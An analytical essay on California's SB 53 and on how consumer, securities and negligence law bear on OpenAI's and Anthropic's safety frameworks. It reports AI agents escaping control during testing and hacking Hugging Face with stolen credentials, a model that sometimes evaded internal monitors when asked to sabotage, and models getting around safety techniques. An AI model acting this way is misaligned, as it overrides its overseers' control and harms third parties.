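The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with the power to act. Outside evaluators such as METR aren't on that list, so this provision wouldn't clearly protect someone in the position of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October.

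### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the new law about a month after it took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

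OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify this in the model's safety report, where it wrote that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and the judgment of in-house experts that the model lacked this ability. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, the safety advocate who later published the list of complaints about Anthropic, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

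Before SB 53, a dispute over what a company's safety commitment meant would have been only an argument between the company and its critics, but now the answer determines whether the company broke the law. The law's good-faith exception covers what a company says about its compliance, but not the duty to comply. A company that sincerely misread its own rule might therefore escape liability for saying it had followed the rule and still be liable for not following it.

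If the old wording did require the safeguards, OpenAI's safety report changed the rule instead of explaining it, and the company should have published a revised framework with a justification. Karnofsky wants to keep routine changes easy, including corrections to unclear sentences. Under SB 53, such a correction is still easy for a company that rereads its framework before a release, but much riskier if critics find the ambiguity first.

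The attorney general's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny any investigation. As of early December, there appears to have been no penalty over the allegation.

### The missing risk tiers

On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as the document SB 53 requires. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year, partly by ignoring the framework.

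According to Forlini, the framework committed OpenAI to assessing each new model in four categories and assigning it a tier from one to three in each. The categories are hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It gave no tiers for any of them in the system cards, where it reports each model's safety tests.

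OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. The Astra system card rated the model under the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project pointed out that this framework has no category for loss of control. Forlini called the omission striking, given how much attention the year's incidents with rogue agents had drawn to that risk.

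The framework's wording commits OpenAI to less than the allegation suggests. OpenAI sets out tiers for only three of the four categories and describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory". It says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and promises to publish "details" of its assessments when a model launches. It doesn't expressly promise to publish the tier, so it could argue that it assigned tiers privately and published enough about the tests behind them.

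That defense is strongest for hacking. The new framework describes Tier 3 in nearly the same terms the old one used for Critical, so anyone who knew that Astra was Critical could work out its tier. The defense is much weaker for loss of control. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade several methods of detection, while a Tier 3 model is so capable and stealthy that monitoring can't reliably rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage, but readers still can't tell which tier OpenAI thought the model had reached.

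SB 53 separately requires a company to publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, along with the results. The state could therefore object to the system cards even if OpenAI is right about its own wording. A subpoena could also show whether the missing tiers were only a reporting failure. If OpenAI's records contain a tier for loss of control from before each release, the company made the assessment but reported it badly; otherwise, it may never have made the assessment.

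By then the state was already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena at the end of September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. When the state sued in November, the front page of its complaint cited older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

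### Two documents at each company

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a legal compliance document separate from their main safety policy. OpenAI's two documents bind the company to different things.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | No category of its own | Three tiers, most of them exploratory |
| Manipulation | Removed in 2025 | Included, but without tiers |
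| Most dangerous level of hacking ability | OpenAI halts development until it has specified suitable safeguards | OpenAI doesn't deploy the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Use inside the company | Safeguards for Critical models | Covered in some cases |
| Help from outside experts | Not the main purpose | OpenAI "may" seek it |

The strongest promise in the table, to halt development, is in the document that OpenAI doesn't designate as its legal framework. That promise is also behind the controls OpenAI imposed on Astra in August. But the legal framework covers more kinds of risk, including manipulation, which it brings back without a tier that anyone could use to check the company's work.

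Anthropic lists its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework together on a page about its voluntary commitments, even though it wrote the compliance framework to meet legal requirements. The compliance framework covers hacking, for which the scaling policy had no threshold at the time of the break-ins. The scaling policy contains the firm duties described earlier, such as publishing Risk Reports and keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Calvin complained that the compliance framework had no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally. SB 53 requires only that a company describe how it manages the risk from internal use, and a description can be accurate without restricting the company much.

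Separating the documents may not keep the main policies out of court. The law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls them, so the attorney general could argue that the Preparedness Framework or the Responsible Scaling Policy also qualifies. OpenAI's statement that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" would support that argument. The ban on misleading statements also applies to anything a company says about managing catastrophic risk. If Anthropic announced that it had followed its main policy when it had not, it could be liable even if the policy wasn't binding.

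### Do companies promise less when they can be fined?

When a safety framework is legally binding, a lawyer reviewing it has good reason to remove commitments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company promises ten separate steps before each release and has a 5 percent chance of missing any one of them. It will miss at least one in about 40 percent of its releases. An equally careful company that promises only two of those steps will break a promise in about 10 percent. The first company will therefore violate the law far more often, even though both may run exactly the same tests.

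OpenAI's legal framework looks like the product of this kind of review. Under it, OpenAI "may" consult outside experts and uses tiers where practicable, and its legal department oversees updates. The timing also looks suspicious, because the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding in February, and less than four months later OpenAI designated a different document as the binding one.

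There are innocent explanations, however. OpenAI also wrote the new document to meet the European Union's code of practice, which calls for a published summary of its safety framework. And Stelling and colleagues found that frontier frameworks were already vague before California could fine anyone over them. Liability may mainly be giving companies a new reason to stay vague, rather than making them vaguer.

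Amodei defended both of Anthropic's documents by saying the company needed flexibility. That argument is weaker because SB 53 lets a company change its published framework at any time if it explains why within 30 days. A company can't ignore a rule that is still in force, but few people would defend the flexibility to do that.

A better argument for separate documents is that companies would stop writing ambitious policies if every sentence could lead to a fine. Anthropic can publish difficult goals and recommendations for the whole industry in its main policy and keep its legal duties in a compliance document. Readers should then expect the compliance document to be modest, but it should still include some rules the company would find inconvenient. Internal use matters a great deal because Anthropic uses its models to do AI research, and if Calvin is right, the compliance document falls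 short on that subject.

Legislators could relieve some of the tension by writing the demanding rules themselves. A company that binds itself risks falling behind its rivals unless a statute binds them too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that in August OpenAI asked for a tougher version of the law, having opposed the original. According to Fortune, it wanted the rules to go beyond reporting. OpenAI may have been trying partly to repair its reputation, but the request would also fit a company willing to accept a burden if its competitors had to carry it too.

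### When a safety assurance becomes evidence of deception

Consumer protection laws applied to the labs long before SB 53. If a company tells customers that its product is safe and has reason to know otherwise, a state can sue it for deception, even if it never published a framework.

Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to their complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

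California's lawsuit of November 16 concerns safety frameworks more directly. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it broke its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. These allegations are untested, but they show how a promise can become part of a legal case. The state would use the promise to show what the public believed, and the broken internal policies to show that the belief was false.

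Much of the lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't depend on its safety promises. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) lists claims that include creating a public nuisance and unfairly developing powerful models without matching safeguards. OpenAI could face both if it had never promised anything about safety. Even the deception claim rests partly on its agents' use of stolen or falsified credentials. The safety assurances widen the lawsuit and may make OpenAI look worse to a judge or jury, but the break-in would have been no more lawful without them.

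Four nonprofit groups took a similar approach on November 12. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies together, even though these companies have made very different safety promises.

California's complaint is less encouraging about candor. OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Early in its complaint, the state cited that figure and warned that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". It also accused OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state believes the company is withholding the "full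 universe of incidents" known to it.

OpenAI is therefore in trouble both for what it admitted and for what it allegedly held back. In the earlier model of a lab that finds its own lapse, a legal investigation worsens the consequences of both disclosing the lapse and hiding it. It also makes discovery more likely, because refusing a subpoena is much riskier for a company than refusing a reporter's request. A lab that isn't yet under investigation may still decide that it is safer if nobody asks for its records.

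### What investors can rely on

American securities law makes a company liable if it misleads investors about something important to their decisions. Courts generally excuse vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, because a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on it. Courts are much less forgiving of specific claims that someone can check.

In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a suit by investors after the company's chief executive violated its ethics code. The judges considered the code aspirational, so Hewlett-Packard had not promised investors that everyone was following it. But in 2012, a federal judge allowed investors to pursue claims against Massey Energy after an explosion killed 29 coal miners. Massey had published accident rates that the investors alleged were false.

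By this reasoning, securities law gives labs a reason to keep reassuring statements vague. A lab that tells investors it takes safety seriously faces little legal risk, but one that says it tested every model before release could be liable if it skipped one. A promise to pause in the future is harder to classify, though investors would have a better case if they could show that the company never meant to keep it.

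Securities law favors detailed warnings, because investors have a weaker complaint if the company described the danger before they bought its shares. Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26, 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages described risks. Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well they were aligned might decline.

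The filing also presents one of Anthropic's safety positions as a commercial risk. The company had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Having disclosed this risk, Anthropic will find it harder to claim later that any resulting losses were a surprise.

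In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company had still played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would accept evaluators working inside the company but would slow down frontier development only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, it delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. If Mowshowitz read the filing correctly, Anthropic did more than it had told investors to expect. Lawyers would usually prefer that to promising too much, but it means outsiders can learn less about a lab's intentions from its legal documents than from its conduct.

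In its November filing, however, Anthropic told investors that the automated-research threshold had been met. The duty to inform them seems to have produced a plainer statement than the company's safety policy had.

A company's warning about risk can protect it from its shareholders while giving a victim evidence to use in suing it. In its complaint, California points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and it calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". The State of AI, a publication on the industry, was therefore only partly right when it argued, before the prospectus came out, that Anthropic's candor about risk was "about to acquire a price".

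### A company's own rules in a negligence case

Someone injured by a model could also sue its developer for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. A developer that breaks its own rule isn't automatically negligent, since the rule may be stricter than the law. But the injured person may be able to show the rule to a jury as evidence of what reasonable care required.

Courts have disagreed for more than a century about whether a company's own safety rules can be used as evidence against it. In *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), Minnesota's highest court refused to let a plaintiff use a streetcar company's rules for its employees this way. It feared that companies with more careful rules would end up worse off, and Karnofsky has a very similar worry about safety policies. But in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a crash involving a police car, California's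 Supreme Court held that an employer's safety rules could be evidence of what due care required. That ruling matters for OpenAI and Anthropic because both are based in California.

Suppose a lab skips a test it had promised to run before every release, and the model then disables a hospital's computers. The promise would make the hospital's case easier to explain, but a lab that had made no such promise could still be held liable, because the hospital could show that other labs run the test. Skipping the test might not be excused even if most labs skipped it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry didn't carry them.

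Under federal rules, and similar ones in California, an injured person generally can't use safety improvements made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent before it. Courts adopted this principle partly so that companies wouldn't be afraid to fix things. Tightening a framework after a break-in therefore carries less legal risk than a lab's lawyers might suggest, at least in a negligence case. The rule doesn't stop an injured person from using as evidence a change that loosened the framework before the accident.

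### Which behavior the law rewards

California's SB 53 gives a company more reason to follow a specific safety rule carefully once it has written one. It also gives the company a reason to write fewer specific rules, since skipping a test it never promised is not a violation. Saying nothing at all is less attractive, because large developers have to publish a framework and a report on each new model, and prosecutors can demand records that critics can't. On the evidence so far, the law's design favors vague wording most, but that evidence is less than a year old and consists mainly of legal texts and accusations that no court has decided.

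Legislators could reduce the advantage of having a vague framework by requiring every large lab to publish the same basic facts for each release. They could ask for a rating in each category of risk, including loss of control, the date of the last test, and the name of whoever checked it. A lab with a detailed framework would then face little more legal risk on those points than a lab with a vague one. Readers of a system card could also compare companies without first working out which of two documents applied.

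A promise also becomes firmer when a lab negotiates it with a regulator. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general announced that his office had secured concessions from OpenAI during its restructuring, including a promise to prioritize safety. OpenAI would presumably find it harder to abandon that promise than to edit its own policy. But the state might struggle to prove a breach of a promise as general as "prioritize safety", so negotiators would also need to ask for specific duties.

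SB 53 also has no stated discount for companies that report their own violations. The penalty depends on severity, and a court or the attorney general might informally consider a confession, but a company can't rely on that. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, if the state would discover one in five unreported violations and fine the company $1 million for each one it discovers, it should fine a company that confesses no more than $200,000 per violation.
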